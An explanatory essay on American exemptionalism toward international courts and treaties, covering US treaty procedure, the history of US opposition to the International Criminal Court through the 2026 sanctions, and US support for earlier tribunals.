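# American exemptionalism toward international courts and treaties

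## What exemptionalism is and how the United States joins treaties

Exemptionalism means supporting an international rule or court only if one's own nationals or practices are exempt from it. Scholars apply the word mostly to the United States. American governments did more than any others to build the legal order that followed the Second World War. *The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order and the Future of International Law*, a 2025 article in the *American Journal of International Law*, calls the United States that order's "principal guarantor". Yet the country has not joined the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and it has never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

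The pattern matters for artificial intelligence because one state might gain a decisive lead in it. Other governments would then want to know whether that state would accept external limits. If it were the United States, its record with courts and treaties would be the obvious evidence to examine.

### Exemptionalism and exceptionalism

In *American Exceptionalism and Human Rights* (2005), Michael Ignatieff sorted American conduct toward human rights law into three types. Exemptionalism means supporting a treaty but escaping its provisions by attaching reservations, not ratifying it or not complying with it. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, for example, it kept the right to execute people for crimes they committed as juveniles. Applying double standards means judging oneself and one's friends more gently than one's enemies,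 as when the United States condemned abuses in Iran and North Korea but excused them in Egypt and Uzbekistan. Legal isolationism is the reluctance of American judges to learn from foreign law. In *Printz v. United States*, Justice Antonin Scalia dismissed a colleague's foreign comparisons, calling such analysis "inappropriate to the task of interpreting a constitution".

Ignatieff thought the United States kept the treaties it had joined no worse than other democracies did. He also pointed out that other countries, including Saudi Arabia, insist on exemptions, which are necessary to get nearly every state into one system. But he argued that no other democracy did all three things to the same extent while claiming to lead the world on human rights.

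In *American Exceptionalism, Exemptionalism, and Global Governance*, John Ruggie distinguished two impulses that are both called American exceptionalism. One is the ambition to build an international order on values that Americans regard as their own. Franklin Roosevelt appealed to it because the public disliked balance-of-power politics. The other, which Ruggie called exemptionalism, is the effort to shield the Constitution and domestic arrangements from that order's rules.

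Both impulses shaped the United Nations Charter. American delegates added a commitment to fundamental human rights. They also added what became Article 2.7, which bars the UN from intervening in a state's essentially domestic affairs, because the Senate would not approve the Charter without the votes of southern Democrats, who wanted to keep racial segregation beyond international scrutiny. In 1954, a weakened version of the Bricker amendment, a proposed constitutional change to limit the president's treaty power, fell one vote short in the Senate. According to Ruggie, presidents have usually led the building of international institutions and Congress has been the main source of resistance, although he considered George W. Bush's administration far more sympathetic to that resistance than any before it.

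Jorgensen (2019), in *America's 'Exceptional' International Law Policy*, recounts that Harold Koh, an international lawyer at Yale, thought Ignatieff's typology combined some distinct practices and omitted others. Koh's own list includes the "flying buttress" mentality, in which the United States supports a treaty regime from outside, as a buttress supports a cathedral wall, but refuses to become one of the pillars inside. Jorgensen objects instead that legal writers use "exceptionalism" both for the belief that America is special and for the habit of seeking exceptions, though the habit need not come from the belief. "Exemptionalism" is the more useful word here because it names only the conduct. A government may seek an exemption out of a sense of national mission, or simply because nobody can stop it.

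### From negotiation to domestic law

Under Article II of the Constitution, the president makes treaties with the "advice and consent" of the Senate, provided that two-thirds of the senators present agree. Stephen Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a survey for the research service of Congress, that in practice the president's officials negotiate the treaties. George Washington went to the Senate in August 1789 to consult it about treaties with the Southern Indians, but observers reported that the visit so frustrated him that he vowed never to repeat it. He and other early presidents soon stopped asking for the Senate's advice during negotiations.

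An American official then signs the treaty. Signing shows an intention to join but does not commit the country to the treaty's terms. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts this duty as customary law, as Taxman notes in a discussion of unratified treaties. A government can end this duty by "unsigning" the treaty, which means announcing that it no longer intends to join.

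Next the president sends the treaty to the Senate. Senators vote on a resolution of ratification, not on the treaty itself, and approving the resolution empowers the president to ratify the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). With all hundred senators present, thirty-four can defeat the resolution. Opponents may also be able to block a treaty without a vote. Hathaway (2008) described the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as languishing in the Senate since 1994 because of a small but determined opposition.

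The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, usually reservations, understandings and declarations (RUDs). A reservation excludes or changes a US obligation under the treaty. An understanding states how the United States interprets a provision, and a declaration states a position on a broader matter, often how the treaty will apply at home. The president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting these conditions. Mulligan treats this power as what remains of the Senate's advisory role, since senators who took no part in the negotiations can still change the result. They can even amend the text if the other side agrees. In 1795 the Senate insisted on suspending an article of the Jay Treaty that let Britain restrict American trade with the West Indies, and Britain ratified without objection.

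The president ratifies a treaty, normally by exchanging or depositing a formal document, and the treaty then binds the United States under international law. A self-executing provision also takes effect as federal law without further steps. A non-self-executing provision binds the country internationally, but American courts will not enforce it until Congress passes a statute. If Congress never does, the United States can be in breach of the treaty and its courts still cannot enforce the provision. The Senate can insist on non-self-executing status when it consents to a treaty.

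Even a statute that implements a treaty may cover less than the treaty appears to. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress made violations a federal crime, and prosecutors later used the law against a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court read the statute narrowly, presuming that Congress had not meant to intrude on ordinary state policing. Congress can also override a treaty in American courts by passing a conflicting statute, because judges apply whichever came later. The treaty still binds the United States under international law, so the country is in breach if it follows the statute instead.

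The United States makes most of its international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 per cent are executive agreements, which presidents conclude without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. Presidents usually draw their authority for these agreements from ordinary legislation, as with the North American Free Trade Agreement, or from an earlier treaty. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement* cites a study of international agreements from 1946 to 1972, which found that 88.3 per cent rested at least partly on statute, 6.2 per cent on treaties and 5.5 per cent on presidential authority alone.

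Formal treaties have become rare. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) reports that Bill Clinton sent the Senate around twenty-three treaties a year, George W. Bush around twelve and Barack Obama about five. Donald Trump sent five in total in his first three and a half years. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) found that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. Non-binding agreements may carry political weight, but they create no legal duty.

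Leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. The Constitution has no rule on withdrawal. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and for the next century presidents and legislators shared the power. In the twentieth century presidents began to withdraw on their own, and that became the norm. When members of Congress sued to stop Jimmy Carter from ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court threw out the case in 1979 without deciding who held the power. In 2020 Justice Department lawyers claimed that it belonged exclusively to the president, and that even a law requiring 120 days' notice to Congress before withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty was unconstitutional. Their opinion binds only the executive branch, but foreign governments still face the risk that a single president may end a treaty that needed the approval of sixty-seven senators.

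Customary international law can bind states without a treaty. It consists of practices that states follow generally and consistently because they believe the law requires them to. A state that persistently objects to a customary rule is not bound by it, unless the rule is one of the few that allow no exceptions, such as the bans on genocide and slavery.

Accepting a rule, by treaty or by custom, also does not mean accepting a court's power to decide whether the state has complied. *Imperial Overstretch of International Law* observes that states may in many instances remain beyond the reach of outside dispute settlement. Compulsory jurisdiction partly fills this gap. Under it, a state consents in advance to be sued before the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Despite the name, a state is free to withhold this consent.

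### Five ways of escaping a constraint

The United States can avoid obligations at each stage of this procedure, and it has repeatedly done so in five ways. It can refuse to join a treaty, either by not signing it or by signing but not ratifying it. It can join with conditions, as it did with the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It can reinterpret a rule it has already accepted. The executive branch often decides first what a treaty requires, and courts give its reading "great weight", though in 2006 the Supreme Court rejected the Bush administration's interpretation of a Geneva Conventions article on wartime detainees. It can withdraw from a treaty. Finally, it can attack the institution that applies the rule. Ruggie counted more than seventy countries that had promised not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, after Washington threatened to cut off military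 and economic assistance.

These forms of exemptionalism do different amounts of damage. A reservation is public and leaves the rest of the treaty in force. Reinterpretation can be harder to detect because the government still claims to comply. Refusing to join a treaty mainly limits a country's own duties, while attacking an institution also harms the states that chose to join it.

Dominant powers sought such exemptions before the United States did. *Imperial International Law* (Krisch 2004) traces four ways in which they withdraw from legal constraint: they narrow the reach of international law, loosen the limits on force, avoid multilateral treaties, and keep away from courts and enforcement. In the sixteenth century, Spain was at the height of its sea power and got weaker European states to agree that their peace treaties did not affect the contest for territory overseas. Krisch's four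 categories describe what a dominant power wants to be free of, while the five ways above describe the legal means, so the two lists overlap but do not match.

He also noticed a quieter method, writing the rules in a body where the states they target have no vote. His example is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 group of rich countries founded in 1989. In 2001 it listed seventeen outside countries or territories as "non-cooperative" with its money-laundering standards and recommended countermeasures against three.

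### How typical the refusals are

The treaties that the United States refuses to join attract more attention than its agreements about mail or military bases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *International Treaties* discusses ten treaties that the country has failed to ratify, but it has entered into thousands of other agreements. Through a lawsuit, Hathaway and her co-authors obtained the State Department's cover memos for the 5,689 executive agreements it reported to Congress between January 1989 and January 2017, about two hundred a year. The true number is probably higher, since the scholars had reason to believe the reporting was incomplete. This count excludes formal treaties, and the Senate approves most of those that reach it, according to the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*.

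So the well-known refusals are a selected sample. They can show how American governments behave when an outside rule would restrict their soldiers, officials or weapons, but not how often they reject a rule. Sovereigntists, who want international rules to bind the country only through its own constitutional consent, emphasize this. The Heritage Foundation's *Treaties in the Age of Donald Trump* (2019) called the number of agreements the United States enters "astonishing" and argued that Trump was discarding only symbolic ones. By its count, he approved just one fewer treaty in his first two years than Obama had in his last two.

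These totals make the record look better than it is, however. Hathaway and her co-authors say that many executive agreements are minor or routine, although others deal with weapons programmes or stationing troops abroad. A postal agreement is little evidence of willingness to accept the authority of a foreign judge. Multilateral treaties are a better test. *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* found that American participation in them declined in ten of sixteen subject categories, including atomic energy, aviation, fisheries and maritime matters. It rose in three: terrorism, corruption and bribery, and NATO.

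## The International Criminal Court

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is harder for the United States to join than most multilateral agreements because it lets foreign judges try individual soldiers and leaders. The United States helped write the Statute, voted against it in 1998, signed it in 2000 and renounced the signature in 2002. In October 2026 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the Court itself.

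### How the Court gets jurisdiction

The Court sits in The Hague and has 125 member states. It tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression committed since July 2002. Under Article 12 of the Statute, it has jurisdiction if the crime took place on a member's territory or if the accused is a member's citizen. The Court therefore has jurisdiction over an American soldier who commits a war crime in a member country, even though the United States has not joined.

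A non-member can also accept the Court's jurisdiction by declaration. The Zoryan Institute's *Rubio's threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail*, a critical commentary from the summer of 2026, points out that Iran could do this to cover American attacks on its soil. The UN Security Council can refer a situation in any country, member or not, to the Court, but the United States can veto any referral that might expose Americans to prosecution.

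The prosecutor can open an investigation after a referral from a member state or the UN Security Council. Without a referral, the prosecutor needs approval from a panel of judges.

Under the rule of complementarity, the Court must leave a case to national courts if a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it, or has investigated and decided in good faith not to prosecute. The rule also protects non-members. The prosecutor must normally notify the states that would ordinarily try the suspects, including non-members, and they have a month to ask the Court to defer to them. But the Court's own judges decide whether a state is "unwilling or unable" to act genuinely, so the United States cannot end a case simply by declaring that it has investigated.

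### What the United States wanted at Rome

The Clinton administration supported a permanent criminal court but wanted the Security Council to control which cases it heard. A 1994 draft by the UN's International Law Commission came close to this. It barred the court from prosecuting cases that arose from a conflict the Council was handling, unless the Council agreed, so any permanent member could have blocked such a case with its veto. At the 1998 Rome conference, delegates instead adopted a compromise from Singapore, which became Article 16. It lets the Court proceed unless the Council votes to suspend the case for twelve months, a period the Council can renew. Because a suspension requires a Council vote, a permanent member can use its veto to prevent one but can no longer block a prosecution alone.

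American negotiators also opposed letting the prosecutor start investigations independently, and they wanted the Court to try a non-member's citizens only with that state's consent. Germany wanted much broader jurisdiction, with the Court able to try these crimes wherever they occurred. South Korea proposed that the Court have jurisdiction if the crime occurred in a member state, the accused was a citizen of one, the victim was a citizen of one, or the accused was present in one. The conference kept only the first two conditions.

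The United States got much of what it wanted in the negotiations. David Scheffer, who led its delegation, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee six days after the vote that the negotiators had strengthened complementarity, protected national security information and secured acceptable definitions of war crimes. The United States had also originally proposed the procedure for notifying states before an investigation. Another provision, Article 98, bars the Court from requesting a surrender that would make a country break certain agreements with the suspect's own government.

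The United States still objected to the court prosecuting nationals of states that had not joined the Statute. On the last day of the conference, its delegation proposed requiring those states' consent. Norway's motion to take no action on the proposal passed by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. The conference then adopted the Statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States, China and Israel said publicly that they had voted against it.

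Scheffer pointed out some odd results of the treaty to the senators. The Court could not prosecute the dictator of a non-member country for massacring his own people at home unless the Security Council referred the case, but it might prosecute American soldiers who intervened in a member country to stop a massacre. A state that joined could exempt its citizens from war crimes charges for seven years, but a state that stayed out could not. These were serious criticisms, but better drafting would probably not have won ratification. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, had warned before the conference that a treaty without an American veto over prosecutions would be "dead on arrival" in the Senate.

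### From signature to immunity agreements

Bill Clinton had the Statute signed on 31 December 2000, the last day it was open for signature. He believed signing would let the United States keep influencing how the Court developed, but he said he would not send the Statute to the Senate and advised his successor not to do so until the Court had met American concerns. On 6 May 2002 the Bush administration notified the UN that the United States did not intend to ratify and that its signature therefore created no legal obligations.

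Congress passed the American Service-Members' Protection Act in July 2002, and Bush signed it on 2 August. The act bars American agencies from cooperating with the Court in many ways. It also cut off military aid to the Court's members, except for NATO countries, other major allies and governments that the president chose to spare. Critics called it the Hague Invasion Act because it authorizes the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans whom the Court detains. The protection extends to officials and soldiers of allies that have not joined the Court, such as Israel. The act contains both parts of exemptionalism, because it shields Americans from the Court while an amendment by Senator Christopher Dodd lets the United States help international efforts to try foreigners for the same crimes.

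The administration also asked other governments to promise not to surrender Americans to the Court. It relied on Article 98, although European governments argued that the article covered only people a state had officially sent abroad, not every American citizen. In July 2003 Washington suspended military aid to thirty-five members of the Court that had not signed such agreements, including Brazil, Colombia and South Africa. A separate law later cut economic aid to states that still refused to sign.

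More than a hundred governments signed the agreements, and no one has ever invoked them, according to the Zoryan Institute commentary. The agreements might still deter requests for surrender. But the pressure also hurt the United States. General Bantz Craddock, the commander of American forces in Latin America, told Congress that the United States was losing contact with the region's officers and that China and others were taking its place. Congress lifted the restrictions on military training in 2006 and on other military aid in 2008.

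The United States used peacekeeping as leverage in the Security Council. It vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia on 30 June 2002, the day before the Statute took effect. Twelve days later the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1422, which asked the Court to refrain for a year from pursuing personnel from non-member states over UN-authorized operations. Many governments objected that Article 16 was meant for suspending particular cases, and that the Council was using it to exempt a whole class of people in advance. Resolution 1487 renewed the exemption in June 2003, but France, Germany and Syria abstained. In 2004, after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison became public, the United States could not find enough votes for a second renewal and withdrew its request.

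The Court's members later granted one permanent exemption. When they defined aggression in 2010, they exempted citizens of non-members from prosecution for that crime unless the Security Council refers the case. The Court can therefore charge an American president who starts an illegal war with aggression only if the United States chooses not to veto the referral. No similar exemption protects American soldiers who commit war crimes on a member's territory.

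### Afghanistan and the first sanctions

For fifteen years the risk to Americans was mostly theoretical. In November 2017 Fatou Bensouda, the Court's prosecutor, asked for permission to investigate crimes in Afghanistan, which had joined the Court in 2003. Her request covered alleged crimes by the Taliban and Afghan government forces, but also alleged torture by American soldiers and CIA officers. The State Department revoked her visa in April 2019. A week later judges refused her request, partly because they expected little cooperation from the governments involved. Appeals judges reversed that decision in March 2020 and authorized the investigation.

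Donald Trump responded in June 2020 with an executive order that allowed sanctions on Court officials, and his administration used it in September against Bensouda and one of her senior colleagues. In January 2021 a federal judge in New York temporarily stopped the government from enforcing the order against four law professors and a human rights group who worked with the Court, because it probably violated their freedom of speech. Joe Biden revoked the order that April, but his administration also rejected the Court's authority to try Americans. His secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said the United States still strongly disagreed with the Court's actions on Afghanistan and Israel.

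Karim Khan, who succeeded Bensouda in 2021, "deprioritized" the American part of the investigation and concentrated on the Taliban and a local branch of Islamic State. He cited limited resources and difficulties with evidence. Biden had already lifted the sanctions, so they cannot fully explain Khan's decision, although he may have been influenced by expecting American resistance.

### Sanctions on judges and prosecutors

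The next confrontation concerned a US ally, Israel. In November 2024 the Court issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister, over alleged crimes in Gaza. Israel is not a member, but Palestine joined in 2015 and the judges had accepted jurisdiction over Gaza on that basis. The US House of Representatives passed a bill to require sanctions, but Senate Democrats blocked it in January 2025. On 6 February Trump authorised sanctions without a vote in Congress by signing Executive Order 14203.

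The order authorizes the government to freeze the property of foreigners who directly take part in the Court's efforts to investigate or prosecute a "protected person" without the consent of that person's country. It also bars them and their immediate families from entering the United States. Protected persons include Americans, as well as citizens of NATO countries and other major allies that have not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

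The administration put Khan on the list first and added four judges in June 2025. JURIST's *US imposes new round of sanctions on ICC officials* reports that it added four more officials in August, three of them over the Israeli warrants and one over Afghanistan. In December Secretary of State Marco Rubio added two more judges, this time as punishment for how they ruled in a particular case. Rubio (2025) explained in *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel* that they had voted with the majority three days earlier to reject an Israeli appeal.

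The sanctions affect much more than property in America, because foreign banks and companies need access to the American financial system. The sanctioned officials have lost credit cards and access to banks in many countries, and they cannot book flights or hotels online. The Zoryan Institute commentary treats these as tolerable inconveniences that provoke more courage than fear, but it was written before the most serious measures, which cut off the institution the judges depend on.

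### The campaign to dismantle the Court

On 13 July 2026 Rubio announced a "sweeping campaign" to dismantle the Court. The State Department listed six measures it was considering. American diplomats could urge members to withdraw and could pressure those that relied on American police or military cooperation. Countries that received American assistance but still recognized the Court's authority over Americans could face closer scrutiny. The department could also recruit other non-members to the campaign, deny visas to Court staff, and expand sanctions to the Court and organizations affiliated with it.

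The Court was already in difficulty. Its members removed Khan that summer over allegations of sexual misconduct, and no trial had been under way for months. On 18 August the administration sanctioned Tomoko Akane, the Court's Japanese president, and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer from Senegal. *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer* (Shelton, 2026) noted that only Russia had previously sanctioned Akane. The U.S. State Department's announcement, *Advancing the United States' Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026), accused the Court of asserting authority over citizens of countries that had never consented to it, and called this a dangerous precedent for all nations.

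In *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*, Quell (2026) counted five members that had announced their withdrawal within a year: Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad. Chad's foreign minister said that an American official had asked his country in July to reconsider its membership. A State Department spokesperson welcomed all five departures, but Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had announced theirs ten months before the campaign began. Venezuela also had its own motive to leave, because the Court had been investigating its officials since 2021.

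In September Trump himself called on members to leave. By the 25th only Nauru had heeded the call, according to Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump's call to abandon ICC* (2026), which uses the island's official name. In November Tajikistan became the fourth country to withdraw since the American push began, after Chad, Venezuela and Nauru, as Reuters reported in *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). Hungary decided to leave in 2025 but later changed its mind, which Human Rights Watch welcomed in *EU Should Build on Hungary's Recommitment to ICC* (2026). A withdrawal takes effect one year after a state gives formal notice, so most of the recent announcements have not yet reduced the membership.

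### Sanctions on the whole institution

On 9 October 2026 Rubio announced sanctions on the Court as an institution. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," he said. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added the Court to its sanctions list under Executive Order 14203, according to its *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026). Americans must freeze and report any Court property they hold, unless a licence or exception applies. By then the government had sanctioned seventeen people and organizations under the order, including Court officials, a UN investigator and three Palestinian human rights groups, according to *October 9, 2026* (2026), a summary of the announcement by the specialist blog Mr. Sanctions.

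The measures cut the Court off from American banks and technology companies and from the use of dollars. American businesses have six months, until 7 April 2027, to end their dealings with it. Four Treasury licences temporarily or partly ease the measures for certain transactions with the Court, telecommunications and business software, pension payments, and matters concerning its detainees.

The Court called the sanctions an assault on the rule of law. In a joint statement, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom strongly disagreed with the sanctions and promised to keep supporting the Court's work. According to *'Piece by piece': Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026), the Dutch government was discussing the EU's "blocking statute" with the European Commission. This stronger measure can forbid European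 companies to comply with foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option", presumably because it would force companies to choose between breaking European law and risking American penalties. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urged the Commission to activate the statute before the American licence expires.

Three of the Court's judges are suing the US government to overturn the sanctions on them and the executive order, as MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reported. Earlier challengers had some success on narrower grounds. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from penalizing two American human rights advocates for assisting the prosecutor, because the order probably violated their right to free speech. Such rulings protect Americans who want to work with the Court but do not restore the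 Court's bank accounts or software.

On 12 November the Court's judges ended the part of the Afghanistan investigation that could have involved Americans. They cited "significant limitations" on the prosecution's ability to investigate and obtain evidence but did not elaborate, according to ABC News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (2026). Prosecutors have appealed. The ruling is weak evidence that the sanctions changed the judges' minds. Its timing suggests that American pressure worked, but Khan had largely abandoned this line of inquiry years earlier.

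A week later in Shenzhen, Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, who was wanted by the Court. In a joint declaration they called the immunity of state officials "of paramount importance" and warned the Court not to abuse its jurisdiction, as The Insider's *Leaders of Russia, China, and U.S. adopt "peace declaration"* (2026) reported.

The Court's members held their annual assembly from 30 November to 7 December. They had moved it from New York to The Hague because American sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some participants away, as ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) explains. They did not adopt American demands to limit the Court's power to investigate political and military leaders. They unanimously created a contact group of up to eleven members to negotiate with non-members, and its immediate priority is to get the sanctions lifted. The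 group must report monthly and cannot make decisions for the members, according to Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026).

The American demands show that exemption remains a goal of the campaign, despite the talk of dismantling the Court. But the methods have changed since 2002. The immunity agreements left the Court free to try everyone else, while the institutional sanctions could severely impair its work on every case, including those the United States supports.

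### Can the Court try citizens of non-members?

The American legal argument starts from the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented to it. An international court also normally cannot decide whether a state has broken the law unless that state has accepted its authority. EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026), an analysis by the international lawyer Marc Weller, calls this a core principle of the classical international system. The Rome Statute concerns individuals, but trying an official for carrying out government policy may require judges to rule on the policy itself. According to the American argument, if a court needs the United States' consent to judge its conduct, prosecutors should not be able to avoid that requirement by charging the people who acted for it.

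Defenders of the Court reply that the Statute imposes no duties on the United States, which need not pay for the Court, give it evidence or surrender anyone to it. They argue that the Court's jurisdiction comes from the country where the crime happened. If an American commits murder in France, French courts can try him without American consent, and France may delegate that power to an international court. Weller adds that any state may try foreigners for the gravest crimes wherever they occurred, as some have done with Nazi war criminals, and that states should be able to pool this power too.

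American practice partly supports the reply. In 1989 a court in Washington convicted Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese citizen, of hijacking a Jordanian airliner and taking hostages, although one of the American laws involved was based on a treaty against hostage-taking that Lebanon had not joined. American officials also backed the Court's investigation of Russians in Ukraine, although Russia has not consented and the Court's jurisdiction is based on where the alleged crimes took place.

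The argument that members can delegate their jurisdiction to the court is stronger than the American objection when an ordinary soldier or intelligence officer is accused of a crime on a member's soil. That person is already subject to local law. The rule that treaties bind only the states that join them protects those outside from new obligations, but it does not exempt their citizens from foreign courts when they travel. The United States can fairly object that an international prosecution is harder to influence than a local one, because there is no host government to bargain with, but this does not show that international law forbids the delegation.

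The Court has sometimes relied on a broader theory. In a 2018 ruling on the expulsion of the Rohingya from Myanmar, a non-member, to Bangladesh, a member, its judges claimed that the Court has an "objective personality", meaning that it exists legally even for states that never joined, as the UN does. Weller finds the comparison "somewhat daring", since the Rome conference was hardly a founding moment like the one in 1945. The American objection has more force against this theory, because a group of states, however large, has no general power to legislate for others. But the Court did not need the theory to have jurisdiction over the crime, because part of it took place in Bangladesh.

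The American argument is also stronger where the member state had limited power to delegate. Host countries often agree that the United States alone will try its troops, as Afghanistan did in a 2014 security agreement. American lawyers can argue that Afghanistan could not hand over to the Court a power it had given up. The usual answer is that a state that promises not to use its jurisdiction still has it. In 2020, the Court's appeals judges left the effect of such agreements to a later stage of the case. Israel makes a similar argument about Palestine, which agreed in the Oslo Accords of the 1990s not to exercise criminal jurisdiction over Israelis.

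The International Criminal Court's jurisdiction is hardest to defend when the accused is a sitting leader. In 2002 the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not issue an arrest warrant for a serving foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, because international law makes such officials immune from foreign courts while they hold office. If Belgium has no power to prosecute a serving foreign minister, it is hard to see how it could delegate that power to the International Criminal Court. The Court's appeals judges answered in 2019 that this immunity has never applied before international courts, but many governments and lawyers dispute their reading of customary international law. The argument that states can delegate jurisdiction over crimes on their territory therefore supports the Court's claim over an American interrogator much better than its claim over a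 serving American president.

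## American support for courts that try others

The United States helped create most of the international criminal courts that came before the International Criminal Court (ICC). It has also helped the ICC when the suspects were Sudanese, Libyan, Congolese or Russian.

### Nuremberg

After the First World War, Britain and France wanted to make aggressive war an international crime. Woodrow Wilson hesitated and his secretary of state rejected the idea, as Kreß (2026) recalls in *80 Years After Nuremberg's Foundational Moment*. By 1945 the United States had become the leading advocate of making aggressive war a crime. It organized the trial of German leaders at Nuremberg with Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Robert Jackson took leave from the Supreme Court to be the chief American prosecutor. The judges convicted nineteen of the twenty-two defendants, and American judges then tried another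 177 people there.

The tribunal's charter covered only the Axis side. The Soviet Union had a judge on the tribunal although Stalin had attacked Poland, the Baltic states and Finland, and Kreß considers it obvious that the Allies could not have charged him. Jackson argued in his opening speech that the law against aggression would also have to apply to the nations sitting in judgment. American conduct came up once, in the case of Admiral Karl Dönitz. The judges declined to punish him for unrestricted submarine warfare, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had stated, at no risk to himself, that his own navy fought that way in the Pacific.

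### Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone

With American backing, the UN Security Council set up tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994. Because the Council can bind every UN member, neither tribunal needed the consent of the states whose citizens it tried. The United States paid roughly a quarter of the tribunals' regular budgets. In 1994 it also lent the Yugoslavia tribunal more than twenty lawyers, investigators and other specialists, when the prosecutor's office had hardly any staff.

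The tribunals had no police, so they relied on governments to arrest suspects. Congress made aid to Serbia depend on cooperation with the Yugoslavia tribunal and set a deadline of 31 March 2001. Serbian police arrested former president Slobodan Milošević the next day. The Serbian government sent him to The Hague on 28 June, the day before a donors' conference that the United States had threatened to skip. American pressure probably mattered a great deal, since Yugoslavia's new president opposed the transfer.

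In 2000 the United States surrendered Elizaphan Ntakirutimana, a Rwandan pastor living in Texas, to the Rwanda tribunal under a law that Congress had passed to allow such transfers. The *American Servicemembers' Protection Act of 2002* bars American agencies from extraditing anyone to the International Criminal Court, but its ban on cooperation does not apply to temporary tribunals that the Security Council creates for a particular country or conflict.

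The Special Court for Sierra Leone was instead based on a 2002 agreement between the UN and Sierra Leone's government. The United States was its largest donor, and its first prosecutor, David Crane, was a former Pentagon lawyer. In 2012 the court sentenced Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, to fifty years in prison. Under its statute, the court could try a peacekeeper only if the country that had sent the peacekeeper was unwilling or unable to do so and the Security Council gave permission.

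### The review of NATO's bombing

The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute had no such protection. It covered war crimes committed anywhere in the former Yugoslavia since 1991, by people of any nationality, with no end date. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for seventy-eight days in 1999 to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo, so its American pilots and commanders came under the jurisdiction of a court their own government had promoted. The Security Council could have narrowed the statute, but Russia opposed the bombing and could have vetoed any change.

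Louise Arbour, the tribunal's prosecutor, set up a committee in May 1999 to assess complaints against NATO. Its work became widely known in December, after Carla Del Ponte had succeeded Arbour. American officials protested, and Del Ponte stressed that she had not opened a formal investigation. The committee's only task was to advise her whether to open one.

The committee estimated that the bombing had killed about five hundred civilians. It looked most closely at strikes on a passenger train, a refugee convoy, Serbia's state television station, the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the village of Koriša. It relied mainly on public documents, and NATO answered its questions only in general terms. In June 2000 it recommended against an investigation. It believed that either the law was too unclear or investigators were unlikely to find enough evidence to charge senior figures, or to charge lower-ranking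 ones with especially serious crimes. Del Ponte accepted the advice. The human rights group Amnesty International concluded that the attack on the television station was a war crime.

The episode shows that the United States could tolerate an outside prosecutor looking at its conduct, but it is weak evidence that the country would have tolerated a trial. The tribunal depended on NATO countries for money and on their troops for arrests, so Del Ponte had good reason to avoid a confrontation, although nobody has shown that this dependence decided the outcome.

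### Darfur

By 2005 the United States was campaigning for immunity from the International Criminal Court. Sudan's government and allied militias were attacking civilians in the Darfur region, and the US government had already called the attacks genocide. A UN commission recommended sending the case to the Court. American diplomats preferred a tribunal in Africa with both international and African judges, but Human Rights Watch (2005) complained that the American draft resolution on accountability would not have authorized any tribunal.

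On 31 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 1593, its first referral to the Court, by eleven votes to none. The United States abstained, as did Algeria, Brazil and China. Paragraph 6 of the resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Refers Situation in Darfur, Sudan, to Prosecutor* (2005), gave "exclusive jurisdiction" to countries that had not joined the Court but contributed people to operations in Sudan. This jurisdiction covered their citizens, officials and personnel for anything connected with operations that the Council or the African Union had authorized, unless the country waived it.

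The exemption kept such people from the Court, and the word "exclusive", read literally, also barred the courts of every other country from trying them. Denmark said after the vote that it did not read the paragraph as limiting national trials for war crimes or torture, and France said its own judges would interpret the paragraph.

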